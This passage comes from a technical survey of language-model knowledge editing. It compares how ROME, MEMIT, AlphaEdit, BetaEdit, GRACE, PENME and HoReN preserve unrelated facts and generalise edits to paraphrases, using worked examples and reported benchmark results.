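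MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J, and recomputes the keys after changing each layer. Guaranteeing the whole edit would therefore require tracking the activation set through the nonlinear steps between the first edited layer and the last.

Small shares can add up over many edits. Hu and colleagues show that after *n* successive ROME edits, the output at an unrelated key has moved by the sum of the *n* full changes, each multiplied by its share. A thousand edits of equal size, each with a 1% share, could move the output by ten times the size of one full change if they all moved it in the same direction, or by about a third of that size if their directions were unrelated. In their GPT-J experiment, continued editing steadily lowered the model's confidence in unedited facts until it lost them.

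### When rewording moves the key

In extreme cases, a single ROME edit ruined the model. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) traced this to a bug in the official code. The code used the averaged key in most of the formula, but in one place in the denominator it used the key of the bare name, with no text before it. The denominator averaged 9.6 in ordinary edits to GPT-2 XL. In the edits that ruined the model, it averaged 0.04, which made the weight change hundreds of times too large.

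In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the edits that caused collapse concerned one-token names at the start of the prompt. The first token has nothing before it to attend to, and its activations look unlike those of any later token. Using the averaged key throughout stopped the collapse, but the edit then succeeded on its intended prompt in only 5% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J, compared with over 90% for ordinary edits. The propagation scalar α accounts for both failures. The tiny denominator in the faulty code is also the numerator of α for the bare name's key, so with the corrected code, that key receives almost none of the edit.

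Putting random text in front of these prompts raised success to 100% in both models. Llama 2 and several other models avoid the problem because their tokenizers add a start marker, so the name never comes first. In the running example, the natural paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" begins with the subject. If the tokenizer keeps the name whole and adds no marker, the paraphrase's key would lie outside any useful ball around the averaged key.

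Ordinary rewording causes milder failures, which are more common when the edit is at a later layer. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested ROME on 100 facts at several layers of GPT-J. Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 lowered success on paraphrases from 99.5% to 73%, while success on the exact prompt fell only from 100% to 94%. They suggest that a reworded prompt can produce a key too far from the edited one for the edit to work.

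### Does the covariance term make edits fragile?

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, argue that *C* itself causes much of the failure of edits under rewording. They gave models several new facts about one subject at once, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. The models reproduced the facts in the wording of the edit, but often failed when a user asked for them in an instruction.

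The researchers compared two lengths, the deviation and the tolerance. The deviation is how far the edit's contribution, Δ*k*, moves when a question or instruction replaces the original wording. For a single ROME edit, it equals |1 − α(*k*)| times the length of *r*. The tolerance is how much random noise can be added to the target value before the model stops giving the new answer. The averages below come from 200 samples.

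| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, one fact per subject | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| Tolerance, several facts per subject | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Deviation with *C*, several facts | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| Deviation with the identity, several facts | 17.4 | 2.2 |

When an edit stores several facts in one value vector, the tolerance becomes much smaller, and the deviation exceeds it. Replacing *C* with the identity matrix reduced the deviation by a third on Qwen, which brought it below the tolerance, and by about 15% on Llama, where it stayed above the tolerance.

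The ball bound helps to explain why whitening magnifies the shift. The factor that multiplies ρ in that bound equals

$$\frac{1}{\lVert k_*\rVert\cos\theta}$$

where θ is the angle between *k*\* and *C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*\*. It is smallest when the angle is zero, as it is for the identity, and any *C* that turns the vector away from *k*\* makes the share change faster with distance. In the two-dimensional example, the identity lowers the factor from 0.81 to 0.45 and raises the guaranteed share at radius 0.25 from 80% to 89%. This concerns the worst direction in the ball, and a particular rewording could still do better with *C*.

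Liu and colleagues' derivation is weaker than their measurements. It assumes that the shift between two phrasings' keys is perpendicular to the edited keys after whitening, but then α would be the same for both phrasings and the deviation would be zero instead of large. Comparing the deviation with the tolerance does not give a guarantee either, because the tolerance comes from ten random noise vectors at each length, and a vector in the worst-case direction could change the answer at a much smaller length. The deviation also leaves out the shift in the unedited part *Wk*.

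The RoSE editor replaces the covariance with the identity matrix and fits the target value to eight phrasings of each fact. On instructed questions, the edited models gave the new answer in 86.7% of cases for Qwen and 87.3% for Llama, compared with about 75% for both with the best earlier method. Removing either change made RoSE worse, so replacing the covariance accounts for only part of the gain.

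### How much reaches other subjects

Although *C* is meant to protect unrelated facts, RoSE preserved them almost as well without it, scoring 63.3% on Qwen against the earlier method's 63.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the keys themselves, which they compared by cosine similarity (1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). Keys for different subjects had an average similarity of 0.04 in Qwen and 0.11 in Llama, while keys for the same subject in different phrasings scored 0.88 to 0.92 in Qwen. For keys of equal length, the propagation scalar under an exact one-fact edit with the identity in place of *C* equals the cosine similarity. In Qwen, a typical unrelated subject would therefore receive about 4% of the edit, and a reworded prompt about the same subject would receive about 90%.

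Hu and colleagues found otherwise in the last layer of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, where subject keys were close to perpendicular only after whitening. Liu and colleagues measured early and middle layers, so both results may be right, but then the identity is a safe substitute only at layers where someone has checked. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, also treat overlap between raw keys as a problem. They collect the keys of 10,000 subjects, find the few directions that hold most of their combined squared length, and remove those directions from a key before editing. They do this because a component that many subjects share carries the edit to all of them.

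Averages also obscure the few pairs of subjects where an edit to one strongly affects the other. Hu and colleagues computed the scalar, with whitening, for all pairs among 128 facts in eleven models. Most values were near zero, but a few were very large. At the first layer of GPT-J, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" scored 1.00, as did "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1", while the highest value outside a handful of such pairs was 0.13. An edit at that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. The researchers attribute the high scores to related content, but a simpler explanation is that the names in each pair end in the same token. GPT-J's first feed-forward layer runs in parallel with attention, so its input at that position depends only on that token.

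Editing methods normally work at later layers, where the model has combined the whole name, but similar names can still have similar keys. In Qwen, Liu and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the keys for "iPhone 16" and "iPhone 11". After an edit saying that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, the model also said he released the iPhone 11, whether the edit used *C* or the identity. The formula uses only the statistics of general text and includes nothing specific to the iPhone 11. Someone who anticipated the problem could also require Δ to be zero at that key, which is always possible when the two keys point in different directions.

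## Can a weight edit be guaranteed to leave other activations alone?

An editor can require the weight change Δ to be zero at many keys, as well as at a single one like the iPhone 11's. Because Δ is linear, it is then also zero at every linear combination of those keys. For example, if Δ*k*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and Δ*k*<sub>2</sub> = 0, then Δ(3*k*<sub>1</sub> − 2*k*<sub>2</sub>) = 0. Preservation is therefore guaranteed over the subspace spanned by those keys.

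### A theorem with a two-line proof

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an editor on this idea. They collect the keys that 100,000 Wikipedia facts produce at the edited layer and make them the columns of a matrix *K*<sub>0</sub>. Let *P* be the projector that removes from any vector its component in the span of these keys, so that *PK*<sub>0</sub> = 0. AlphaEdit adds Δ*P* to the weights instead of Δ.

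> For every weight change Δ and every key *k* in the span of *K*<sub>0</sub>, (*W* + Δ*P*)*k* = *Wk*.

For the proof, write *k* = *K*<sub>0</sub>*c* for some vector of coefficients *c*. Then

$$(W+\Delta P)k = Wk + \Delta\,(PK_0)\,c = Wk$$

The theorem holds for any new fact, any size of edit and any later layers. It can also cover whole prompts. An edited matrix acts on the keys at every token position. If all of a prompt's keys at the first edited layer lie in that layer's protected span, the layer's outputs don't change, and the next edited layer receives the same keys as before the edit. If the keys at each later edited layer also lie in that layer's protected span, the model's output on the prompt stays exactly the same.

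AlphaEdit computes *P* from the square matrix *K*<sub>0</sub>*K*<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup>, which is much smaller than *K*<sub>0</sub>. A direction *x* with *x*<sup>T</sup>*K*<sub>0</sub>*K*<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> = 0 also satisfies ‖*K*<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup>*x*‖² = 0, so no sampled key has any component along it. These directions form the null space and are the eigenvectors of *K*<sub>0</sub>*K*<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> with eigenvalue zero. If they are the columns of *U*, then *P* = *UU*<sup>T</sup>.

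Since the theorem takes care of the sampled keys, AlphaEdit drops the penalty that MEMIT uses to protect them. It chooses Δ to minimise

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2$$

where *K*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>1</sub> hold the new facts' keys and target values, and *K*<sub>p</sub> holds the keys of earlier edits. The last term only discourages changes to earlier edits, so the theorem does not cover them.

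For the first edit to a single subject key *k*\*, solving this gives the propagation scalar

$$\alpha(k) = \frac{(Pk_*)\cdot(Pk)}{1+\lVert Pk_*\rVert^2}$$

The edit can use only the part of *k*\* outside the protected span. If *Pk*\* = 0, the scalar is zero everywhere and the edit has no effect. For example, if the Wikipedia sample contained Pittsburgh's subject key, exact protection would also preserve the old twin city stored for Pittsburgh.

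### A key that lies almost in the span

Suppose keys have three coordinates and the sampled keys span the plane where the third coordinate is zero. For an edit at *k*\* = (2, 1, 2), the projection gives *Pk*\* = (0, 0, 2), and the scalar is α(*k*) = 0.4*k*<sub>3</sub>. The table compares this editor with the same editor without the projection.

| Key | Part of its squared length in the protected plane | Share of the edit without *P* | Share of the edit with *P* |
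|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2), the edited key | 56% | 90% | 80% |
| (8, 4, 0) | 100% | 200% | 0% |
| (8, 4, 1) | 99% | 220% | 40% |
| (0, 0, 10) | 0% | 200% | 400% |

The theorem applies to the key (8, 4, 0), which receives none of the edit. The key (8, 4, 1) lies only about 6 degrees off the plane, but it receives 50% as much of the edit as the edited key does. Without projection, it would receive 220%. For a key perpendicular to the plane, however, projection makes the interference worse.

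In general, ‖*Pk*‖ is the distance from *k* to the protected span, and

$$\frac{|\alpha(k)|}{\alpha(k_*)} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert Pk\rVert}{\lVert Pk_*\rVert}$$

So the edit stays contained if the edited key lies much farther from the span than the keys meant to be protected. This condition is hard to meet because subject keys also come from ordinary text. If a sample captures ordinary text well, the edited key will tend to lie close to the span too, and the editor must then make a larger weight change to write the same fact.

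Fang and colleagues' own results show that edits can still affect other facts. They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, using CounterFact, a dataset of false facts paired with test prompts about similar subjects. The edited model gave the new answer the higher probability in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On the prompts about similar subjects, it gave the right answer the higher probability in 67.9% of cases, down from 89.5% before editing. MEMIT did worse, at 51.6%, but a drop of more than 20 points is still far from the zero change that the theorem gives for sampled keys.

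### The exact null space contains only zero

A key in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 coordinates, and 100,000 sampled keys will normally span the whole space. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that *K*<sub>0</sub>*K*<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> is typically full-rank, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is zero. The exact projector is then *P* = 0, so the theorem remains true but does not allow any change to the weights.

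AlphaEdit gets around this by treating small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues give 0.01 as their cutoff, and Liu, Liu and Li use 0.02. If one divides the matrix by the number of keys, each eigenvalue is the mean squared component of the sampled keys along one direction, so the editor treats a direction as free when the sampled keys have mostly small components along it. In the example above, suppose the sampled keys have third coordinates of 0.1 or −0.1 instead of exactly zero. The mean square is 0.01, below the 0.02 cutoff, so the editor still treats the third direction as free. A sampled key such as (8, 4, 0.1), which is supposed to be protected, now receives 4% of the edit, and these small shares can add up over many edits.

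Liu, Liu and Li call this effect knowledge leakage, and define it as

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\rVert_F$$

where *V*<sub>0</sub> = *WK*<sub>0</sub> holds the original outputs, Δ is the sum of all edits so far, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They measured it over 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing, with or without the term for earlier edits, and was often higher than MEMIT's.

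AlphaEdit was designed for zero leakage but leaks more than MEMIT, which was not, probably because AlphaEdit dropped MEMIT's penalty on disturbing sampled keys. AlphaEdit instead projects the edit into an approximate null space and counts any remaining disturbance as zero. Within that space, only the general penalty on the size of the edit limits leakage, and that penalty treats a direction that ordinary keys use slightly the same as one they never use.

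### Repairing the leak

BetaEdit keeps the projection but restores the penalty by adding λ<sub>1</sub>‖Δ*PK*<sub>0</sub>‖² to the quantity that the editor minimises. It also counts the keys of earlier edits as protected when it computes *P*. It recomputes *P* only every 1,000 edits because doing so takes a lot of compute.

Liu, Liu and Li then made 10,000 edits one at a time, on CounterFact and on the question-answering dataset ZsRE. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B's top prediction matched the new answer on edited prompts and the reference answer on unrelated prompts.

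| | New facts, CounterFact | Unrelated facts, CounterFact | New facts, ZsRE | Unrelated facts, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.3% | 21.8% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT, with a penalty for disturbing earlier edits | 0% | 0% | 93.2% | 44.2% |
| BetaEdit | 73.2% | 10.2% | 96.6% | 43.9% |

AlphaEdit's score on CounterFact had fallen to zero by 5,000 edits, when BetaEdit still scored 89.0% on new facts. But the gap depends on the model. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit still scored 82.6% after all 10,000 CounterFact edits, slightly below BetaEdit's 86.0%.

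On Llama 3, removing either of BetaEdit's changes left the model useless after 5,000 CounterFact edits. The model also collapsed when the penalty's strength λ<sub>1</sub> was 0 or 10, while a value of 10,000 left too little room for new facts. BetaEdit manages leakage better, but it gives up the exact guarantee that motivated the projection. Even where it worked, the score on unrelated CounterFact facts fell by more than half.

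Earlier edits also complicate an exact guarantee. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, note that AlphaEdit computes its projector *P* only once, so *P* ignores the keys that later edits add. Their editor, EvoEdit, updates *P* after each batch. It takes the part of the new keys that lies outside the protected span, finds an orthonormal basis *Q* for it, and replaces *P* with *P* − *QQ*<sup>T</sup>. They prove that the protected span is then exactly the span of the original and edited keys, provided that no small components are cut off. In practice the method does cut them off, so the proof only bounds the error.

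The exact version would also limit the number of edits. Each independent key it protects removes one dimension from the null space, so a layer with 14,336 coordinates can protect at most 14,336 independent keys, counting both the original sample and the edits. If the original sample has full rank, no dimensions are left for the first edit.

The token position at which a fact is written also matters. The methods above edit at the subject's last token, which differs between facts. When Liu, Liu and Li edited at the prompt's last token instead, they ruined Llama 3 within 2,000 edits, even with a penalty to protect earlier edits. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys overlap. Liu, Liu and Li expect similar trouble when several edits share a subject.

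### What the reproduction found

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original experiments with the official code. After 2,000 edits, their scores for new answers, paraphrases and similar subjects were within about two points of the published ones on all three original models. But the edited models' text was often incoherent. This seems partly due to a bug in the code that generates text for several prompts at once. Replacing that code fixed the unedited models' text, but the edited models' text remained poor. The researchers could not determine whether the editing or another fault in the code was responsible.

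They also name two conditions for the guarantee to cover the knowledge one wants to keep. The editor must have found the right module and token, or it will protect directions that are mostly unrelated to that knowledge. The guarantee also holds only for the fixed sample used to compute *P*, so it does not establish what happens as edits accumulate.

Beyond the original 3,000 edits, the results became worse and more erratic. At 5,000 edits, all four models tested preferred the new answer only about half the time, no better than guessing. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered to 97.8% and Llama 3 8B to 69.4%, while the other two stayed near half. Leakage that builds up steadily doesn't easily explain this recovery, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is an artefact of the evaluation. Llama 3 8B still lost much of its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam,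 fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones declined sharply after about 5,000.

AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, where the edited models assigned the new CounterFact answer a higher probability than the original less than half the time. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that it failed on Gemma 2 because an extra normalisation step after the feed-forward block violates the assumptions behind the projection. That step may well prevent AlphaEdit from writing new facts, but it can't invalidate the preservation theorem, because if the block's output at a protected key is unchanged, normalising it gives the same result as before.

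### Which text the sample comes from

We can still calculate an edit's average effect on prompts outside the sample. If *C* is the key covariance of some body of text, the mean squared change in the layer's output over that text is the trace of Δ*C*Δ<sup>T</sup>, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. If this number is 0.01, at most 1% of the keys can have their outputs move by a distance of 1 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.01. This bound applies only to text that *C* describes, and it is weaker than the theorem because it allows exceptions without identifying them, but it still holds when the sample is full-rank.

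Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how edits affect other text in *Moir*. They argue that MEMIT and AlphaEdit, like ROME, depend on the preservation text only through *C*. Nearly everyone estimates *C* from Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or code. Directions important for solving equations can therefore have small eigenvalues in *C*, and an editing method that targets unused directions will put its edits there.

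Their alternative, Moir, estimates *C* from text that the model generates itself. Each of 100,000 passages starts with one random token from the vocabulary, and the model continues it for up to 256 tokens. Starting with only the usual start marker worked less well, because more than half the passages from one model opened with the same chat-formatting token. With a random first token, the passages included code, mathematics and several languages.

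On Qwen3 8B, the choice of text strongly affected mathematics performance after editing. The unedited model solved 88.2% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in one batch, it solved 10.9% when *C* came from Wikipedia and 79.9% when it came from the model's own text. Scores on general knowledge and common sense stayed near their original levels in both cases, so a test limited to encyclopedic questions would not have revealed the damage.

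OLMo 2 7B allowed a more direct test because its developers have published its training data. The comparison below comes from 2,000 edits made with MEMIT in a single batch.

| Source of *C* | GSM8K problems solved | New facts | Paraphrases of new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 35.1% | 82.9% | 44.3% |
| The model's training mixture | 48.5% | 78.7% | 38.3% |
| The model's own text | 48.3% | 76.7% | 38.6% |

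The model solved 77.3% of the problems before editing, so even with the better sources of *C*, its accuracy dropped by a large amount. Those sources also lowered the scores for new facts and paraphrases by several points. Kwon and colleagues conclude that Moir preserves editing quality on average, but in this comparison, broader protection made the edit less effective.

The cutoff for small eigenvalues involves the same tradeoff, since a lower cutoff protects more directions but leaves fewer for new facts. Kwon and colleagues chose the cutoff separately for each model, using whichever of four values between 0.0005 and 0.02 gave the best results on held-out data. The span that AlphaEdit protects therefore depends on a tuned setting as well as on the choice of text, and neither determines whether a new prompt's key lies inside it. Anyone with access to the model can check a single prompt by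 running it and computing ‖Δ*Pk*‖ at each token position and edited layer.

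## What do editors that act only inside an activation ball guarantee?

An editor that changes weights has to control how the change affects every other activation. Some editors avoid this problem by leaving the weights unchanged. They keep a list of stored activations and override the layer's output only when a new activation falls close to one of them. The best-known editor of this kind is GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (2022) to correct a deployed model's mistakes one at a time over thousands of edits.

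### Keys, values and radii

GRACE wraps one layer *f* of the model and keeps a table, the codebook, whose entries each have a key *k*, a value *v* and a radius ε. The key is the activation that entered the layer when the model made the mistake. The value replaces the layer's output. GRACE finds it by gradient descent, typically in 100 steps, so that the model gives the right answer. The radius sets how near to the key another activation must be to get the same value.

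For an activation *h*, GRACE finds the nearest key *k<sub>i</sub>* and outputs

$$\begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \lVert h-k_i\rVert < \varepsilon_i \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

GRACE uses only the nearest key, so each entry acts everywhere in its ball except at points nearer to another key. In models that generate text, GRACE replaces the output only at the prompt's last token.

To add an edit, GRACE measures the distance *d* from the new activation to the nearest key. It then compares *d* with the sum of that key's radius ε and a default radius ε<sub>0</sub>, the method's main setting.

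- If *d* is larger than ε + ε<sub>0</sub>, the new ball would not touch the old one, and GRACE adds an entry with radius ε<sub>0</sub>.
- If the balls would touch and both edits have the same answer, GRACE enlarges the old radius to ε + ε<sub>0</sub> and adds nothing.
- If they would touch and the answers differ, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to *d*/2.

Suppose ε<sub>0</sub> = 1, the first key sits at 0 on a line, and a second edit arrives at 1.5. If the second edit has the same answer, the first ball grows to radius 2. If it has a different answer, both balls get radius 0.75, and a paraphrase of the first edit at −0.9 loses its correction. The third rule can also enlarge a ball. For example, if a key has radius 0.1 and a conflicting edit arrives at distance 1, the key's radius becomes 0.5. Because later edits can change a ball's radius, any earlier check of which prompts fall inside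 it needs to be repeated.

### What holds by construction

GRACE changes no weights, and it alters the layer's output only when the activation lies inside a ball. A prompt whose activation lies outside every ball therefore gets exactly its old answer. This preservation guarantee needs no assumption about other token positions and no sample of the text to protect. It also permits edits, which AlphaEdit's exact guarantee usually does not.

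Inside a ball, the layer outputs the same stored value for every activation, whereas after a ROME edit its output changes as the activation moves away from the key. If everything else in the model stayed as it was for the edited prompt, running that prompt once would prove that the model gives the new answer for every activation in the ball.

But rewording a prompt also changes the residual stream and the earlier token positions. GRACE fits the value using those from one prompt, so another prompt in the same ball can get the same value and still lead to a different answer.

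The guarantee also covers only the layer's output, not the whole answer a user sees. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made single GRACE edits to Llama 3 8B for 3,000 questions and asked another model to judge the answers. 99.2% were right when they cut each output to the length of the correct answer, but 30.1% were right when the model wrote until it stopped by itself. Edited models often gave the correct answer and then continued with repetition or errors, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

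### How many rephrased questions the balls catch

Hartvigsen and colleagues measured coverage on T5, a question-answering model with 60 million parameters. They edited it with some phrasings of each question and held out others. With a default radius of 0.1, 60% of the held-out questions fell inside a ball by the time the codebook had 547 entries, and the model answered most of those correctly. Larger radii covered more questions with fewer entries but interfered more with the model's other answers.

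In its main test, with a default radius of 0.5, GRACE stored 1,000 edits in 137 entries. The model's score on its original test questions fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Because GRACE changes nothing outside the balls, the whole drop must come from false entries, meaning test questions whose activations fell inside a ball.

Coverage is much worse in decoder-only models, which most current chatbots use. When Yang and colleagues put a task instruction before each edited question, the share of answer tokens that Llama 3 8B got right fell from 0.998 to 0.412, even though the test supplied the correct earlier tokens of the answer at every step. The share was 0.036 when the model had to continue from its own output. The instruction had evidently moved most activations out of their balls. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports the same pattern after 2,000 consecutive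 edits. Of the existing editors tested, GRACE preserved unrelated answers best but did poorly on paraphrases.

*WISE* (2024) attributes the failure to shrinking radii. If an edit with a different answer falls inside an existing ball, it is less than ε from the key, so both radii end up below ε/2. Ten such conflicts at one key would leave less than a thousandth of the original radius. Rizwan and colleagues counted such conflicts for the rule that GRACE shares with a related editor, MELO. After 300 CounterFact edits, stored with paraphrases, the codebook had 1,554 entries, and the rule had reduced 268 radii and lost 301 keys.

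Shrinking can't fully explain this failure, because the initial ball was already too small. Yang and colleagues made each edit separately, so no second entry could shrink the first one's ball, and the instruction still made GRACE fail.

### Similar wording puts prompts close together

Enlarging the balls helps only if paraphrases lie nearer to the edit than unrelated prompts do. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with triples from CounterFact, each consisting of an edited prompt, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated prompt that shares many of its words. They use the term "lexical bias" for the tendency of shared words to bring activations closer together. At the second layer, the unrelated prompt was closer than the paraphrase to the edited prompt in 46% of triples for T5-small, 10% for GPT2-XL and 11% for Llama 2 7B.

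In those cases, as with the Pittsburgh and Portsmouth prompts, no ball around the edit can include the paraphrase and exclude the unrelated prompt. The percentages understate the difficulty for two reasons. Each triple contains only one paraphrase and one unrelated prompt, whereas a ball needs a single radius that separates all the paraphrases from all the unrelated prompts. Rizwan and colleagues also chose the second layer because the bias is weak there. It was stronger in the middle layers, possibly because attention has by then mixed information from all the tokens.

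Their editor, PENME, tries to move the prompts apart before drawing the balls. A small network *g*, with two layers and one ReLU step between them, maps each activation to a new vector of the same size. During training, each pair of an edit *x* and a paraphrase *p* adds the first of these terms to the loss, and each pair of an edit and an unrelated prompt *n* adds the second:

$$\tfrac12\lVert g(x)-g(p)\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\max\big(0,\;m-\lVert g(x)-g(n)\rVert\big)^2$$

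Training therefore pulls paraphrases towards their edit and pushes unrelated prompts away until they are at least a distance *m* from it. Similar but distinct edits also push each other apart. For CounterFact, each edit came with one paraphrase from the dataset, three more written by ChatGPT and half of the dataset's unrelated prompts. Each edit then gets its own radius,

$$\delta = \max_j \lVert g(x)-g(p_j)\rVert + \tau$$

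which is the distance to the farthest training paraphrase plus a margin τ for unseen ones.

The table shows the projection's results on prompts not used in training. The last four rows come from a test with 2,000 CounterFact edits.

| | T5-small | GPT2-XL | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompt nearer than paraphrase, original activations | 46% | 10% | 11% |
| Unrelated prompt nearer than paraphrase, after projection | 6.4% | 2.8% | 0% |
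| Paraphrases that received the edit, GRACE | 14.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Unrelated prompts left alone, GRACE | 86.0% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Paraphrases that received the edit, PENME | 80.8% | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| Unrelated prompts left alone, PENME | 78.7% | 84.7% | 86.9% |

Rizwan and colleagues scored PENME on how often a paraphrase fell inside the right edit's region and how often an unrelated prompt fell outside every region, so the scores directly measure coverage and false entries. On Llama 2, PENME covered about 91% of paraphrases, and about 13% of unrelated prompts were false entries. GRACE had almost no false entries on the same model, but it covered 0.2% of paraphrases.

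The projection had separated every test triple on Llama 2, yet 13% of unrelated prompts fell inside an edit's region. Each triple compares an unrelated prompt with only one edit, while the codebook holds 2,000. Rizwan and colleagues found that an unrelated prompt often fell in the region of a different edit, one with a large radius because its training paraphrases were far apart.

### Why radii fitted to known prompts are too optimistic

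Users will type prompts that were not used to fit the regions, and on Llama 2 it was harder to separate paraphrases from unrelated prompts among such unseen prompts. The farthest paraphrase was 0.83 from its edit in the training set and 1.59 in the unseen set. The nearest unrelated prompt was 0.80 away in training and 0.62 away in the unseen set. The average distance rose slightly for paraphrases, from 0.240 to 0.254, and fell slightly for unrelated prompts, from 1.44 to 1.38.

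The overall averages for the other two models are less consistent. In GPT2-XL, for example, unseen paraphrases were slightly nearer. But when Rizwan and colleagues compared distances edit by edit, unseen paraphrases were slightly farther away and unseen unrelated prompts were clearly nearer in all three models.

A larger margin τ applies edits to more of the distant paraphrases, but also to more unrelated prompts. With a very small margin, PENME almost never applied edits to unrelated prompts but missed many paraphrases.

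Training a new projection for every edit would be impractical, so Rizwan and colleagues also trained one on 2,000 other CounterFact facts, froze it, and then added edits one at a time. On Llama 2, coverage fell to 81.8% for CounterFact and false entries stayed at about 13%. On zsRE, coverage fell from 96.6% to 79.2%, and false entries rose from 1.3% to 28.4%. A projection that works for one style of prompt may need training on new data to work for another.

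The projection also changes the shape of the region where an edit applies. This region contains every *h* with ‖*g*(*h*) − *g*(*k*)‖ < δ, where *k* is the edited prompt's activation. It is a ball after projection, but in the original space it can be bent, split into several pieces or extend without limit in directions that *g* ignores. Testing whether one activation is in the region is still easy, but proving something about all activations in it would require a verifier to handle *g* as well.

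PENME normally stores the new answer as text. When a prompt matches, it stops the model and returns that text, so the answer no longer depends on the other token positions. Inside the region, PENME therefore works as a lookup table, and the guarantee covers the entire output. Rizwan and colleagues also tried a more flexible version, which puts the stored fact into a new prompt and lets the model write the answer. After an edit that made Dresden the twin city of Shanghai, Llama 2 repeated the new fact but then falsely wrote that both cities had once belonged to the German Empire.

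### Angles instead of distances

In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) blame GRACE's low coverage on its use of Euclidean distance. They argue that an activation's direction identifies the fact, while its length mostly reflects the wording and length of the prompt. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction but are 5 apart, so a ball of radius 1 around either one excludes the other.

Their editor, HoReN, averages the activations of the last 60% of the prompt's tokens and rescales the result to length 1. It does the same for the stored keys. A query *q* matches its nearest key *k* if their dot product, which is now the cosine of the angle between them, exceeds a threshold *c*. For vectors of length 1,

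$$\lVert q-k\rVert^2 = 2-2\,q\cdot k$$

so the test still uses a ball, but one drawn after rescaling. In the original space, the region is a cone with no limit on length. Fang, Xie and Ran set *c* to 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B, which allows an angle of about 32 degrees, and to 0.55 for Qwen2.5 7B, which allows about 57.

The size of the region matters as much as its shape. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) ran GRACE with cosine distance and an initial radius of 1.0. If cosine distance has its usual meaning of one minus the cosine, that radius includes every activation within 90 degrees of the key, so the first edit would act on half of the activation space.

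HoReN keeps GRACE's preservation guarantee because an unmatched prompt runs through the original model. But inside the cone, HoReN adds the stored value to the layer's output instead of replacing the output. The result, *f*(*h*) + *v*, still varies with *h*, so a proof for one activation no longer covers the others in the cone.

### One small step towards the stored keys

Before the test, HoReN moves the query slightly towards the keys it resembles. It gives each key a weight

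$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta\,q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,q\cdot k_j}}$$

with β = 20, averages the keys with these weights, and rescales the average to length 1. Calling the result *u*, it replaces the query by 0.9*q* + 0.1*u*, again rescaled. This is a damped version of the update in a modern Hopfield network, a type of memory that retrieves a stored pattern by repeatedly moving a noisy input towards it.

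Fang, Xie and Ran tested the two changes separately on Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 zsRE edits. GRACE with averaged activations scored 0.07 on paraphrases. Rescaling to length 1 raised the score to 0.33, and the extra step raised it to 0.93. The score for leaving unrelated prompts alone was at least 0.99 in all three versions.

The first gain does not prove that cones fit paraphrases better than balls do. Distances and cosines have no common scale, so the cones may have been larger than the balls. For example, if a key had length 10, a cone of 32 degrees around it would include activations of the same length up to 5.5 away, while GRACE's initial radius in these experiments was 1.

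The second gain is surprisingly large for such a small step. Adding a vector of length 0.1 to one of length 0.9 can turn it by at most arcsin(1/9), or about 6.4 degrees, whatever the codebook contains. So a query must start within about 38 degrees of a key to match it at Llama's threshold of 0.85. If nothing else differed between the two versions, the extra paraphrases all started between 32 and 38 degrees from the key they matched. Lowering the threshold to about 0.8 might have matched many of them without any step, but the comparison kept the threshold fixed.

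### Why more steps would capture everything

Repeating the step seems attractive because each repetition brings paraphrases closer to their key. Fang, Xie and Ran prove a theorem about the standard, undamped update that explains the danger. That update replaces *q* by the weighted average of the keys, *T*(*q*) = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>k<sub>i</sub>*. They define

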